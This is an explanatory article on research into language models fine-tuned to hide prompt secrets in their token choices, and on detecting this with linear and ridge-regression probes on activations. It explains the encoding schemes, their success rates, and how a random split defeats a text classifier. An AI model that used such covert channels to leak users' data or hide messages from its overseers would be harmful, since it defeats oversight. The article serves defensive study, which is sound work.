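# Recovering hidden bits and secrets from a language model's activations with linear probes

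## Hidden messages, activations and linear probes

A language model writes text one small piece at a time, and someone who retrains it can teach it to hide a message in its choice of pieces. Hiding messages in ordinary-looking text is called linguistic steganography, and it is much older than computers. But with a language model, the person who runs it and publishes its text may not know the text contains a message. One way to detect the message is to record the numbers the model computes as it writes and fit a linear probe, a very simple statistical model, to predict the hidden message from them.

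Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026), in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, study how this can happen to a careful institution. The paper's lay summary gives the example of a bank or hospital that does not trust outside companies with private data, so it downloads an openly available model, runs it on its own servers and cuts the servers off from the internet. But somebody trained the model further before uploading it. When a prompt contains a secret, such as a short password after the word "secret", the model writes a fluent, unremarkable answer whose wording encodes the password. The institution then publishes or emails the answer, and anybody who knows the code can recover the secret from it. Cutting the network connection does not prevent this, because the institution releases the text on purpose.

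In this setting, the attacker acts on the model only during training. The defender gets the model afterwards and can run any prompt on it and inspect everything it computes, but doesn't have the key, which is the rule for turning words back into bits. The *base model* is the model before the extra training, and the *modified model* is the model after it.

This kind of attack depends on a good deal of luck, because users must put secrets into their prompts in the form that triggers the model, and the attacker must be able to see the resulting text. Westphal and colleagues note that their success rates apply only when both conditions are met, and that their secrets are only four letters long. Their results therefore show that the attack is feasible, but not that it works for secrets of realistic length.

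### How ordinary text carries bits

Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. At every step, the model computes a probability for each token in the vocabulary and picks one. Usually several tokens would read naturally. For example, an answer to a question about mooring a sailboat can begin with "A" or "I". Choices among such tokens can encode a hidden message.

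Suppose the vocabulary had only four words: *cat*, *dog*, *run* and *jump*. The attacker assigns 1 to *cat* and *dog*, and 0 to *run* and *jump*. To send a 1 and then a 0, the model writes either animal followed by either verb, so "dog run" and "cat jump" carry the same message. The recipient can decode it knowing only how the vocabulary is split, without the prompt or the model. In the 8-billion-parameter models of Westphal and colleagues, each half of the vocabulary holds about 64,000 tokens, so at most steps either half contains an acceptable token, though not always the one the model would otherwise have produced.

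ASCII, the standard computer code for English characters, converts each character of the secret into eight bits. For example, "o" is 01101111 and "s" is 01110011. A four-letter secret is 32 bits, so at one bit per token the model needs 32 tokens to send it, which is a sentence or two. There are 26⁴ = 456,976 possible secrets of four lower-case letters. Dividing the vocabulary into more groups would let each token carry more bits (two with four groups, log₂ *n* with *n* groups), but the model would have fewer words to choose from at each step and the prose would probably be worse.

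*TrojanStego* (Meier, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) was the first demonstration that a model can learn to hide secrets in its text without anyone steering its output as it writes. The researchers split the vocabulary by whether a token's number is odd or even, and fine-tuned two open models of about 8 billion parameters, Llama and Ministral. Their best-known figure, 87%, is the share of secrets recovered with all 32 bits correct (an *exact match*). This result is for Llama, on secrets that were absent from its training but prompts that were present in it. The abstract refers to held-out prompts, but the detailed results don't support this. With new prompts, the rate was 56%.

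Accuracy on single bits was much higher, at 99.2% on the familiar prompts and 97.1% on the new ones. The two measures differ because one wrong bit makes the whole secret wrong. If errors were independent across positions, 99.2% bit accuracy would give only about 77% of secrets fully correct (0.992³²), and 97.1% would give 39%. The observed rates are higher, so the errors must cluster in particular outputs. Bit accuracy also slightly overstates how well the model does. Every lower-case letter in ASCII begins with 011, so 12 of the 32 bits are the same for all secrets, and a model can get those right without reading the secret.

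An attacker who sees several outputs with the same secret can recover it more reliably by taking a majority vote on each bit. Voting over three outputs raised Ministral's exact-match rate from 78% to 97%, and the rate ranged from 87% to 100% across the four models that Meier and colleagues trained. But the channel was fragile. Surrounding the secret with a long stretch of unrelated text cut the share of correct bits from 96% to 71%, and further training on about 1,500 harmless examples cut it to 65%, where guessing would give 50%. Annotators who knew what to look for also judged single outputs correctly about four times in five, often because of an odd spelling or a stray capital.

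The odd-even rule is also easy to guess. Westphal and colleagues found that a standard classifier learns it perfectly from examples, so they replaced it with a split that depends on a secret random number. A defender who has the text and suspects a message may then still be unable to read it. Tests for statistically unusual text can also flag harmless models, because any fine-tuning changes how a model writes. However, the defender has access to the model as well as its text.

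### What the model computes while it writes

Before a model can calculate with a token it has to replace it with a vector, a list of numbers that training has settled on for that token. This is the token's *embedding*. The vector then passes through a stack of *layers*, each of which adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, write the step as

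h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ. Attn is attention, the part of the layer that brings in information from other tokens, and h′_ℓ is the vector after attention's output is added. MLP is a small network that processes each position separately. Attention is how a secret in the prompt can reach the positions where the model writes its answer.

An *activation*, or hidden state, is the vector at one layer and one token position. In Llama 8B, it has 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the next token.

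*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on new examples. It changes the weights, the stored numbers that determine what each layer does. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of them, which takes a lot of compute and memory for a large model. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a less demanding method, low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small extra matrices in each layer. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, it reduced the number of trainable values by a factor of up to 10,000. Meier and colleagues and Westphal and colleagues each used both methods. With either method, the modified model has the same number of layers as its base and activations of the same length, so a defender who has both models can take the same measurement at the same place in each.

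### The linear probe

A linear probe takes an activation x and computes

y = Wx + b

where W is a matrix of weights and b a constant. The researcher starts with a set of activations for which they already know some property, and chooses W and b so that y comes as close to that property as possible. The model itself stays frozen throughout. When the property is a yes-or-no matter, W shrinks to a single row and a logistic function turns the result into a probability; for Llama 8B that leaves 4,097 numbers to fit. Fitting them amounts to finding a flat boundary in the space of activations, with the ones on one side and the zeros on the other. The basic idea is simple, as Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, remarks in a critical review of the method. The difficulty lies in what one may conclude from a good score.

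Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced these probes to study what each layer of an image classifier contributes. They fitted a separate probe at each layer to predict what the image showed. They compared the probes to thermometers, which take readings in many places without disturbing what they measure. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the probes' error fell from 99% on the raw image to 31% near the end, with almost no increases along the way.

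No layer can contain more information about the picture than the layer that feeds it, but later layers can hold that information in a more useful form. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of raw computer code for the same lion. The code contains more information, but only the photograph would let a person recognize the lion in time to escape. A linear probe measures usefulness in this sense, including for secrets. The secret is in the prompt in plain text, so the model has it from the start. A probe can show how plainly the secret, or its encoded form, appears in the activations at the positions where the model writes its answer.

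The probe is kept linear because a larger one, though it would probably score higher, may compute the hidden bits itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if activations lose no information about the input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from them. A big neural network could read the letters of a secret from the activations and then work out the hidden bits on its own, in which case the defender would learn nothing from its success about what the model does.

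Hewitt and Liang also measured the effect with probes on ELMo, an earlier language model. The real task was to label each word with its part of speech. For comparison, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, which a probe could learn only by memorising it.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% |

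The larger probe scored a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real task and more than twenty points higher on the meaningless one. The linear probe also memorised a lot, since it scored 71.2% on the meaningless task.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues against the preference for simple probes. It recommends using a more complex probe, because a linear probe's failure shows only that the information is harder to extract, not that it is missing.

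The objection is sound for probes that fail, and Barez and colleagues also acknowledge that low accuracy may mean only that the probe is too weak. But a defender who wants to know whether fine-tuning has made a secret more readable needs to measure how easy it is to read, and a weak probe does this better than a strong one.

There is also some reason to expect linear probes to find something. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, observe that transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, pass information through linear maps at several points, including the final step from activation to token scores. They argue that any feature such a map reads must lie along directions that stay the same across contexts. In one test, they trained a small transformer on modular division with a nonlinear final step in place of the usual one. The model reached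 about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%, except in training runs where a regular geometric structure formed anyway. A hidden bit can influence the text only by influencing the token scores, so one might expect it to appear in roughly linear form late in the network. However, the argument covers only features that a linear map reads, and membership in an arbitrary half of the vocabulary may not be one of them.

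Even a linear probe can score well by memorizing the examples it was fitted on, so researchers test it on others. Westphal and colleagues recorded 1,000 answers, each with a different secret, and fitted their probes on 800 of them. An activation of 4,096 numbers has far more dimensions than there are examples, so a flat boundary exists for practically any assignment of zeros and ones to those examples, even a random one. A perfect score on the 800 would therefore be no evidence that the activations encode the secrets. Only the score on the other 200 counts, because their secrets are new to the probe, although the letters in them are not.

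A defender can use such a probe to predict either the bit a token carries or the secret in the model's prompt. To predict the bit, the defender needs examples labeled with the correct bits, and so must already know the attacker's rule or have worked it out. The defender can predict the secret without knowing the rule, because they write the test prompts, know the secret in each one, and can fit a regression from the activations to the embeddings of the secret's letters.

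## Reading hidden bits with one classifier per position

The bit probe is for a defender who knows how the attacker turns letters into bits. Westphal and colleagues call this a white-box scenario, in which somebody has reverse-engineered the encoding and wants to know whether the bits appear in the model's activations. They fit a separate classifier for each bit of the message, so a 32-bit secret takes 32 classifiers at each layer.

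### The protocol

The researchers draw 1,000 different four-letter secrets at random and put each one into a prompt. The prompts differ completely in style from those in the model's training. This makes the test harder, because a model that learned to send messages only in reply to familiar prompts may not send them here. The model writes 32 tokens in reply to each prompt. Token 1 should carry bit 1 of the secret, token 2 should carry bit 2, and so on.

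While the model writes, the researchers record its activations at each of the 32 positions, at four evenly spaced layers. The follow-up paper, *Now You (Still) See Me* (Westphal, Douglas and colleagues, 2026), places the four layers a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the way through the model. In Llama 8B, which has 32 layers, these would be layers 8, 16, 24 and 32.

Take position 5 at the last layer. There are 1,000 activations for it, one per secret, and the label of each is the fifth bit of its secret. With ASCII, the label is 1 if the secret begins with "o" (01101111) and 0 if it begins with "a" (01100001). The researchers first rescale each of the 4,096 numbers in the activation to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one across the examples (z-scoring), so that a few large components don't dominate the fit. Then they fit a logistic regression:

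p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

Here x is the rescaled activation, w is a list of 4,096 weights, b is a constant and p is the estimated probability that the bit is 1. The probe predicts a 1 when p is above one half, which happens exactly when w·x + b is positive.

They fit on 800 secrets and test on the other 200. Doing this for 32 positions and four layers takes 128 probes per model, each with its own weights. *Bit accuracy* at a layer is the share of correct predictions over all positions and all test secrets:

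bit accuracy = correct predictions / (32 × 200)

The base model goes through the same procedure. It hasn't been trained to send anything, so its tokens have no particular relation to the labels, but its prompt also contains the secret.

### How accuracy changes from layer to layer

Base models level off at around 60%. Modified models generally stay close to them through the middle layers, then rise sharply to 95–100% at the last layer. Because only four layers were measured, the jump could happen anywhere in roughly the last quarter of the network.

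There are two exceptions. The jump does not appear when an attacker's scheme uses embeddings both to turn letters into bits and to divide the vocabulary. The alternatives Westphal and colleagues try are ASCII for the first step and a split into odd and even token numbers for the second. The other exception is Ministral-8B with full fine-tuning, which is generally harder to tell from its base with bit probes, whatever the scheme.

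### What a guesser would score

Westphal and colleagues give 50%, the score from random guessing, as the baseline. This is right for the two of their four schemes that convert letters to bits through embeddings. In those schemes, each bit splits the alphabet at the median along a random direction, so 13 letters get a 1 and 13 get a 0, and a guesser can't expect to beat 50% at any position.

For the two ASCII schemes it is wrong. Because every lower-case letter begins with 011, 12 of the 32 bits never vary. A guesser who gets those right and tosses a coin for the other 20 scores (12 + 10)/32 = 68.75%. Slightly better is possible, since 15 of the 26 letters have a 0 as their fourth bit, 15 have a 0 as their fifth and 14 have a 0 as their sixth. Always guessing the more common value gives 71.2%. (Capitals all begin with 010 and lead to the same figures.)

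So it is hard to know what "around 60%" means for a base model under an ASCII scheme. If the average counts the constant positions as correct, a base model at 60% gets only 36% of the remaining bits right, which is worse than random guessing. Either the researchers left these positions out, or the base models scored somewhat higher than 60% on ASCII. They don't mention the issue, and the detection code they promise to release does not seem to be public yet. The scikit-learn library, which they cite for their other probe, raises an error if you fit a logistic regression to labels that are all the same. If they used it here too, their code must handle the constant positions separately, perhaps by dropping them or by filling in the only possible answer.

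Some evidence suggests that the average includes the constant positions. The abstract says modified models beat base models by at most 33%. If this means percentage points of bit accuracy, a modified model at 95–100% implies a base model at 62–67% or higher. If 12 positions are constant, a perfect probe would beat one that guesses the other bits at random by only 31 points, which is close to 33. Westphal and colleagues also report some base scores from a test with masked messages: 67 ± 4% and 64 ± 5% for the versions built on ASCII, and 61 ± 3% and 60 ± 4% for those built on embeddings. The ASCII scores are roughly what such guessing would give. However, masking should make the constant positions vary, so I would not put much weight on this match.

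The uncertainty matters more for base models than for modified ones. If 12 of the bits never vary and are always predicted correctly, 95% accuracy on a modified model still means that 92% of the varying bits are right. For a base model, 67% accuracy on ASCII would be no evidence of the secret, while 60% on an embedding code would be slight evidence.

A control experiment would establish the chance level without this arithmetic. Hewitt and Liang introduced the standard measure, *selectivity*, which is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on a control task with random labels. A suitable control, used in *Refit the Probe* (2026), shuffles whole sequences of labels among the examples and fits the probes again. Here, each answer would be paired with the bits of another secret. Each position would keep its proportion of zeros and ones, so the control score would show how well a probe can do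 without any information about the secret. On the three tasks in *Refit the Probe*, the scores available from position alone were 50%, 24% and 18%, and the control probes scored within 0.3 points of them.

Hewitt and Liang's own control tasks are stricter, because their random labels follow a fixed rule that a probe can learn. The equivalent here would be to assign each letter a random eight-bit code that the model has never had to send. Each letter appears at a given position in about 31 of the 800 secrets used to fit the probe, so a probe that can identify the letter from the activation could learn any code assigned to it. If the probe did as well on the invented code as on the attacker's, it would be identifying letters, which are in the prompt anyway, and computing the bits itself. Westphal and colleagues use the base model for comparison instead.

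### Fitting accuracy and sampling error

A classifier's accuracy on the 800 secrets used to fit it is not evidence that it can read the hidden bit, because the activations have far more dimensions than there are examples. Requiring w·x + b to equal 1 or −1, according to the label, gives 800 equations with 4,097 unknowns. These equations have a solution for any set of labels, unless some of the activations are combinations of others.

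*The Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Logistic Regression* (2017) shows that when labels are unrelated to the data, a perfect boundary almost certainly exists once there are more than half as many features as examples. The ratio of features to examples here is 4,096/800, or about 5.1, which is ten times that limit. A defender would need more than 8,192 secrets to get below it. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) extends the result to labels that depend on the features, where the limit is lower. Both results assume normally distributed features. Activations aren't normally distributed, but the equations above hold without that assumption.

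When a boundary separates the examples perfectly, the weights also have no best values, because doubling w and b always brings every p closer to its label. In practice, a penalty on large weights or a stopping rule ends the search. Westphal and colleagues allow at most 1,000 rounds. Their scores depend to some extent on these settings, though probably not much where the signal is strong. Where it is weak, 800 examples may be too few to find the right direction among 4,096 dimensions, so the plateau near 60% may understate how much information the earlier layers contain.

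Accuracy on the 200 test secrets is an unbiased but noisy estimate of a probe's true accuracy. The standard error for one position is √(p(1 − p)/200), where p here is the true accuracy. At 50% this is 3.5 points, which gives a 95% margin of about ±7 points. Among 128 probes with no signal, the best would score about 59% by chance, so a single position with a score like that is weak evidence of a signal.

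Averaging over 32 positions reduces the margin of error, but it is unclear by how much, because the predictions are not independent. The eight bits of a letter depend on the same letter, and one garbled answer can spoil many bits at once. At 60% accuracy, the margin would be ±1.2 points if all 6,400 predictions were independent, and about ±7 if all 32 bits of a secret were right or wrong together. The reported margins of ±3 to ±5 for base models fall in between. A jump from 60% to 95% is far too large to be noise, but a difference of a few points between two models may well be.

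### From bits to whole secrets

At 97% bit accuracy, a secret has about one wrong bit on average. If the errors were independent, about 38% of secrets would be recovered without error. Otherwise, the exact-match rate could range from 4%, if each error fell in a different secret, to 97%, if all the errors fell in the same few secrets.

The figures below are for messages decoded from the models' text output, without a probe. The first four rows come from Westphal and colleagues and the last two from the follow-up. All the models were trained on a mix of hidden messages and ordinary tasks.

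| Model and scheme | Bit accuracy | Exact match if errors were independent | Observed exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, LoRA, ASCII with odd-even split | 94.8% | 18% | 26.7% |
| Ministral 8B, LoRA, ASCII with embedding split | 97.1% | 39% | 49.8% |
| Llama 8B, full fine-tuning, embeddings for both | 97.5% | 44% | 48.3% |
| Ministral 8B, full fine-tuning, ASCII with embedding split | 98.9% | 70% | 73.8% |
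| Phi-4 14B, LoRA, ASCII with embedding split | 96.8% | 35% | 37.5% |
| Ministral 8B, LoRA, ASCII with embedding split | 97.6% | 46% | 61.5% |

Errors cluster in every row, though only slightly in some. The table leaves out one published pair of figures, which is impossible. Westphal and colleagues report 56.7% exact match and 53.1% bit accuracy for Ministral with full fine-tuning and embeddings for both steps, but bit accuracy can't be lower than exact match, because every bit of an exactly matched secret is right. The bit accuracy is probably the mistaken figure, since every other bit accuracy in that comparison is above 94%.

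Exact match is also very sensitive to small changes in bit accuracy. When bit accuracy is near 97%, a change of 0.1 points moves exact match by about 1.2 points if errors are independent. Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 0.7, which makes the models' choice of tokens more random, changed bit accuracy by at most 0.4 points outside the faulty row, but lowered exact match by as much as 7.8 points.

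The paper reports only average bit accuracy for the probes, which is not enough to calculate the exact-match rate, the share of secrets recovered whole. If errors are independent, probes that are 95% accurate at all 32 positions would recover 19% of secrets whole. Probes that are perfect at 28 positions and 60% accurate at the other four would have the same average but recover only 13%. Bit accuracy is still more useful for detection, because at 60% per bit the exact-match rate would be practically zero, and a defender relying on it could not tell a weak signal from none.

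### Does the last layer only restate the output?

The jump at the last layer may occur only because the probe is reading the next token just before the model outputs it. The model computes that token from its last activation, and the token carries the bit.

*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), a study of a model called Huginn, writes the final step as

z = RMSNorm(h) W_U

where h is the activation, RMSNorm rescales it, z holds the token scores, and W_U is the *unembedding matrix*, with one column for each token in the vocabulary. Llama's final step has the same form. If the model always picks the token with the highest score, then h fixes the token and therefore the bit.

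It also determines the bit in a nearly linear way, at least when the vocabulary is split by embedding, so that a token's bit depends on which side of a plane its embedding lies. If the columns of W_U are arranged at all like the embeddings, moving h perpendicular to the plane raises the scores of one half of the vocabulary and lowers those of the other, and a linear probe only needs to find this direction. The odd-even split has no such direction to begin with, because token numbers are arbitrary. But answers use only a small part of the vocabulary at any one position, and a probe can learn which of the common tokens are odd.

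If this account is right, bit accuracy should jump in the late layers, when the model settles on a token. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes earlier work that applied the unembedding matrix to every layer of GPT-2 and found that the decoded predictions converge fairly steadily on the final one. In some other models, the top decoded token is often the input token in more than half of the layers. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) cautions that such readings are less reliable at early layers, because those layers are not trained for use with the unembedding matrix.

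Westphal and colleagues don't make clear whether they pair each bit with the activation that produces its token or with the next one, when the token is fed back in as input. If they used the next one, the token's embedding would be present from the first layer. With the embedding split, a probe could then read the bit from it almost directly, and modified models would score well at early layers too. Their scores jump only at late layers, so the activations are probably the ones that produce the tokens.

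If the probe only recovers information already in the output, its accuracy should also match the accuracy of decoding the text, and it roughly does. Probes reach 95–100% at the last layer, and decoding the text gives 94.8–98.9% in the comparison above, excluding the faulty row, although the models and prompts differ.

Ministral with full fine-tuning also fits. After training on Wikipedia passages, it sends 73–75% of secrets intact when the prompts are in a familiar style, but only 2–29% when they are not. The probes use unfamiliar prompts, so the output may contain little of the message for them to recover. Llama with full fine-tuning is less clear. Under three of the four schemes it sends at most 6% of secrets intact on unfamiliar prompts, yet bit probes on Llama do well under most schemes. The activations could contain more of the message than the text does. But the text may still have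 most of the bits right, since 90% bit accuracy with independent errors would give an exact-match rate of 3%.

The scheme that uses embeddings for both steps is a problem for the explanation that the probes only read the model's output. It divides the vocabulary in the same way as the scheme that combines ASCII with the embedding split, so the last activation should determine the bit equally well in both. With LoRA and Wikipedia training, models using the embedding-only scheme still send 37–45% of secrets intact on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that about 97% of the bits in their text are right. A probe that read the output should score about the same, but the published probes don't. A mismatch between the labels and the code the model learned would produce this result, but there is no direct evidence of one, and Westphal and colleagues offer no explanation.

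Even so, the last-layer probes probably recover mostly information that is already in the output. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model has trained on test questions, compares each probe with the best classifier that uses only surface differences. Here, the natural surface classifier is the attacker's decoder, which looks up which half of the vocabulary each token belongs to. A defender who has the full code can run this decoder on the model's answers and compare the result with the secrets in the test prompts, without examining the model's internals. This is easier for the defender than for the attacker, who sees only text and must retokenize it. When the researchers retokenized Wikipedia passages with Llama's tokenizer, 7.3% of tokens changed bits under the odd-even split and 0.45% under the embedding split.

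To add something, the probe would have to find bits in activations whose next token does not reveal them. For example, one could try to predict bit 20 from the activation that produces token 1, and compare the modified model with its base. The closest published evidence is from the middle layers, where the modified models look much like their bases.

In the follow-up, Westphal and colleagues assume outright that the activations determine the output tokens. It follows that

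H(S | R) ≤ H(S | Y)

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the secret S, given either the activations R or the text Y. Whatever the text reveals, the activations reveal at least as much. So any model that leaks through its text must also leak through its activations, but a linear probe may not be able to read the leak. The follow-up drops the bit probe altogether.

The other drawback of bit probes is that the defender has to know the code, though perhaps not all of it. If the labels are the bits of the secret, as the low scores of base models suggest, the defender needs to know how letters become bits but not how the vocabulary is split. A defender could try ASCII, which is an easy guess, on a suspect model whose split is unknown. A high score would reveal a hidden message that the defender could not yet decode from the text. But in an embedding code, the bits depend on eight random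 directions that only the attacker knows, so the defender has no labels for a bit probe and has to predict the letters of the secret instead.

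## Recovering the secret's embedding and scoring it by cosine similarity

For a defender who doesn't know the code, Westphal and colleagues use the letters of the secret as labels instead of the hidden bits. This *embedding probe* predicts the four letters from the activations. They call this a gray-box scenario because the defender only needs to suspect that the model is encoding something.

In practice, the defender needs some knowledge of the secret's format as well as a suspicion. In the experiments, only the instruction in each prompt was unfamiliar to the model. The secret came in the same format as in training, for example after the label "secret:". A model that has learned to react to this label may send nothing without it, so a real defender would have to guess the label or try several. They would also need a rough idea of what the secrets look like, because a model trained to leak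 account numbers might not send four random letters.

A regression predicts numbers, so the defender first has to turn the letters into numbers. Westphal and colleagues look up the model's own embedding of each of the four letters and join the four vectors end to end. The probe has to predict the resulting vector, called the *secret embedding*. Numbering the letters from 1 to 26 would be a poor choice, because it would arbitrarily place "b" halfway between "a" and "c".

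### Shortening the vectors

Each letter's embedding in Llama 8B has 4,096 numbers, so the four together have 16,384. The researchers reduce these to 128 with *principal component analysis* (PCA), a method that finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. If you plot people's heights against their arm spans, the points lie close to a slanted line, and a person's position along that line is nearly as informative as the two measurements. That position is the first principal component. Each further component is measured along a direction perpendicular to the earlier ones and, as *Multivariate Analysis of Functional Metagenomes* explains, captures as much of the remaining variance as possible. The 128 numbers kept for each secret are its positions along the first 128 of these directions.

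Reducing the target to 128 components with PCA loses nothing for these secrets. PCA first subtracts the average from all the vectors, so the 26 centred letter embeddings add up to zero and span at most 25 dimensions. The targets for four-letter secrets therefore span at most 4 × 25 = 100 dimensions, and the last 28 components are always zero.

The researchers join the activations of all 32 output positions at one layer, which gives 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers per answer, and also use PCA to reduce these to 256. A thousand answers can vary in up to 999 directions, so this step may discard much of the variation. PCA also chooses directions without using the secrets. The test prompts rotate through only five instructions, such as writing a short story or explaining a concept, and much of the variation in the activations must come from the instruction and the wording of the answer. If the secret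 affects the activations only slightly, the 256 components could miss some of its effect. The researchers don't report how much variance the components retain.

### Ridge regression

The probe that links the two sets of numbers is a *ridge regression*, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Let X be the table of activations, with 800 rows (one for each secret used for fitting) and 256 columns, and let Y be the table of secret embeddings, with 800 rows and 128 columns. The regression looks for a table of weights B that minimises

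‖Y − XB‖² + λ‖B‖²

The first term is the total squared error of the predictions, the second is the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Westphal and colleagues use λ = 1. Unlike logistic regression, which needs repeated rounds of adjustment, ridge regression has an exact solution:

B = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

Here Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For 256 components and 128 targets, B holds 32,768 weights. The probe also has a constant for each target, which the penalty usually excludes. Centring X and Y before the fit ensures this, as Hastie notes in *Ridge Regularization* (2020).

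When two columns of X are nearly identical, XᵀX is close to having no inverse, and ordinary least squares may give one column a huge positive weight and the other a huge negative one. The penalty prevents this by adding λ to the diagonal of XᵀX. It also pulls all weights towards zero, which trades "a small amount of bias for a potentially substantial variance reduction" (*Mathematics of Data Science*, 2026).

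How strongly it pulls depends on the component. Hastie shows that the penalty multiplies the part of the fit along each principal component by

d² / (d² + λ)

where d² is the sum of the component's squared values over the examples. Components that vary a lot keep nearly all of their influence, and those that barely vary lose most of it.

With λ = 1, the penalty probably has a tiny effect in these experiments. In the follow-up, Westphal and colleagues rescale the components to a variance of one. For 800 examples, d² would then be 800 and the factor 800/801, a reduction of about a tenth of a percent. The first paper doesn't mention rescaling for this probe, but the penalty would halve a component's influence only if its variance were as low as 1/800. The 256 largest components of 131,072 activation values are unlikely to have variances that small. So the cut to 256 components limits overfitting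 more than the penalty does, and the regression is close to ordinary least squares.

A larger penalty might well have given better scores. Hastie notes that shrinking the weights helps most when there are many features per example or when the signal is weak, and recommends choosing λ by testing several values on data held back from the fit. Neither paper reports choosing λ this way. Hastie also describes solving the regression using a matrix with one row and one column per example, however many features there are. A defender could use this method to fit the regression on all 131,072 activation values with an 800 × 800 matrix and skip the PCA step, though the choice of λ would then matter a great deal.

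In the formula, B depends linearly on Y, so the embedding probe's predictions can also be obtained without fitting to embeddings. A defender could describe each letter by 26 numbers, a one for the right letter and zeros for the others, and fit the same regression to those. Multiplying its predictions by the table of letter embeddings would give exactly the embedding probe's predictions, as long as PCA has lost nothing from the target. The method therefore doesn't assume that the model stores the secret as input embeddings. The model may never have received these embeddings anyway, because a tokenizer can split a four-letter string into pieces longer than one letter. The choice of embeddings does affect the score, because confusing two letters lowers the score less if their embeddings are similar.

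### Cosine similarity and its chance level

Westphal and colleagues score each prediction by its *cosine similarity* to the true secret embedding. For two vectors u and v, this is

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where u·v is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and ‖u‖ and ‖v‖ are their lengths. The result is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Length makes no difference, so a prediction that is half as long as it should be loses nothing. The paper reports the average over the 200 test secrets and gives 0 as the score of a random prediction.

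A cosine similarity of zero is the right baseline only because PCA centres the vectors. Raw embeddings often share a large component. If the letters' embeddings did, then without centring, a probe that always predicted the average secret would score well above zero without learning anything about any particular secret.

The cosine between a random prediction and the target is rarely exactly 0. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives the distribution of the cosine between two random directions in m dimensions, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√m. In 100 dimensions the standard deviation is 0.1, so a random prediction will occasionally reach 0.3 on a single secret. But the average cosine over 200 independent test secrets has a standard error of only 0.1/√200, or about 0.007.

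The follow-up changes the measure slightly. At each layer ℓ, it defines

q_ℓ = E[ |cos(f_ℓ(R_ℓ), φ(S))| ]

R_ℓ stands for the activations at that layer, f_ℓ for the probe, φ(S) for the embedding of the secret S, and E for the average over test secrets. The absolute value is new, and it turns a cosine of −0.1 into 0.1.

Negative and positive errors no longer cancel, so a random prediction now scores above zero. In d dimensions its cosine is roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1/√d, and the average absolute value of such a variable is

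√(2/π) × 1/√d = √(2/(πd))

For d = 100, the chance level is 0.08. The follow-up draws its secrets from 95 printable characters instead of 26 letters, so its target can have up to 4 × 94 = 376 dimensions. The chance level would be 0.04 if the researchers kept all of them, or 0.07 if they kept 128 components as before.

These figures are for a target that varies equally in all directions. If a few directions account for most of the differences between letters, the chance level is higher. It would be 0.18 if the target varied equally in 20 directions and not at all in the others.

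The absolute value barely changes high scores, because practically no cosines are negative when they average 0.5 and vary by about 0.1. But near the bottom of the scale, the absolute value compresses differences. A probe whose cosines average 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.1, gets a q of about 0.12, which is only 0.04 above chance. Without the absolute value, it would score 0.10 above chance. This rarely matters, because even base models usually score well above chance.

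### What a cosine of about 0.5 can mean

Westphal and colleagues give exact cosines only for a test with masked messages. In that test, a Ministral model trained with LoRA reached 0.51 and the base models scored 0.25 to 0.35. A cosine of 0.51 does not mean that half of the secret's letters were recovered.

Suppose each of the four letters contributes a vector of length 1, so the secret's true embedding has length √4 = 2. Suppose also that a probe recovers the first letter perfectly and nothing about the other three. With no information about a letter, least squares predicts the average, which is zero because the embeddings are centred. The prediction is therefore the first letter's vector followed by zeros. Its length is 1 and its dot product with the true embedding is 1, so the cosine is 1/(1 × 2) = 0.5. In general, recovering k of the four letters gives a cosine of √(k/4).

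Assuming equal contributions is reasonable here because every position draws from the same 26 letters. In a particular secret, however, a letter whose embedding lies far from the average will count for more than the others.

A probe can also reach the same score by recovering a little about every letter. Suppose the 26 embeddings are all equally far apart, and the activations narrow each letter down to m equally likely candidates. The best prediction is the average of the candidates' embeddings, and its cosine similarity with the true letter's embedding is √((26 − m)/(25m)).

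| What the prediction contains | Cosine | Secrets still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the alphabet ruled out for each letter | 0.20 | 28,561 |
| Each letter narrowed to four candidates | 0.47 | 256 |
| One letter exactly, nothing of the others | 0.50 | 17,576 |
| Each letter narrowed to three candidates | 0.55 | 81 |
| Two letters exactly, nothing of the others | 0.71 | 676 |
| All four letters exactly | 1.00 | 1 |

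A score of 0.51 could therefore mean that one of the four letters leaked, or partial information about all four. An attacker would have to try 17,576 passwords in the first case and perhaps 150 in the second.

The score also depends on what a probe outputs for the letters it fails to recover. A probe that recovers one letter and predicts the average for the other three has a cosine of 0.5. If it picked those three at random instead, its cosine would fall to about 0.25, although it had extracted just as much information.

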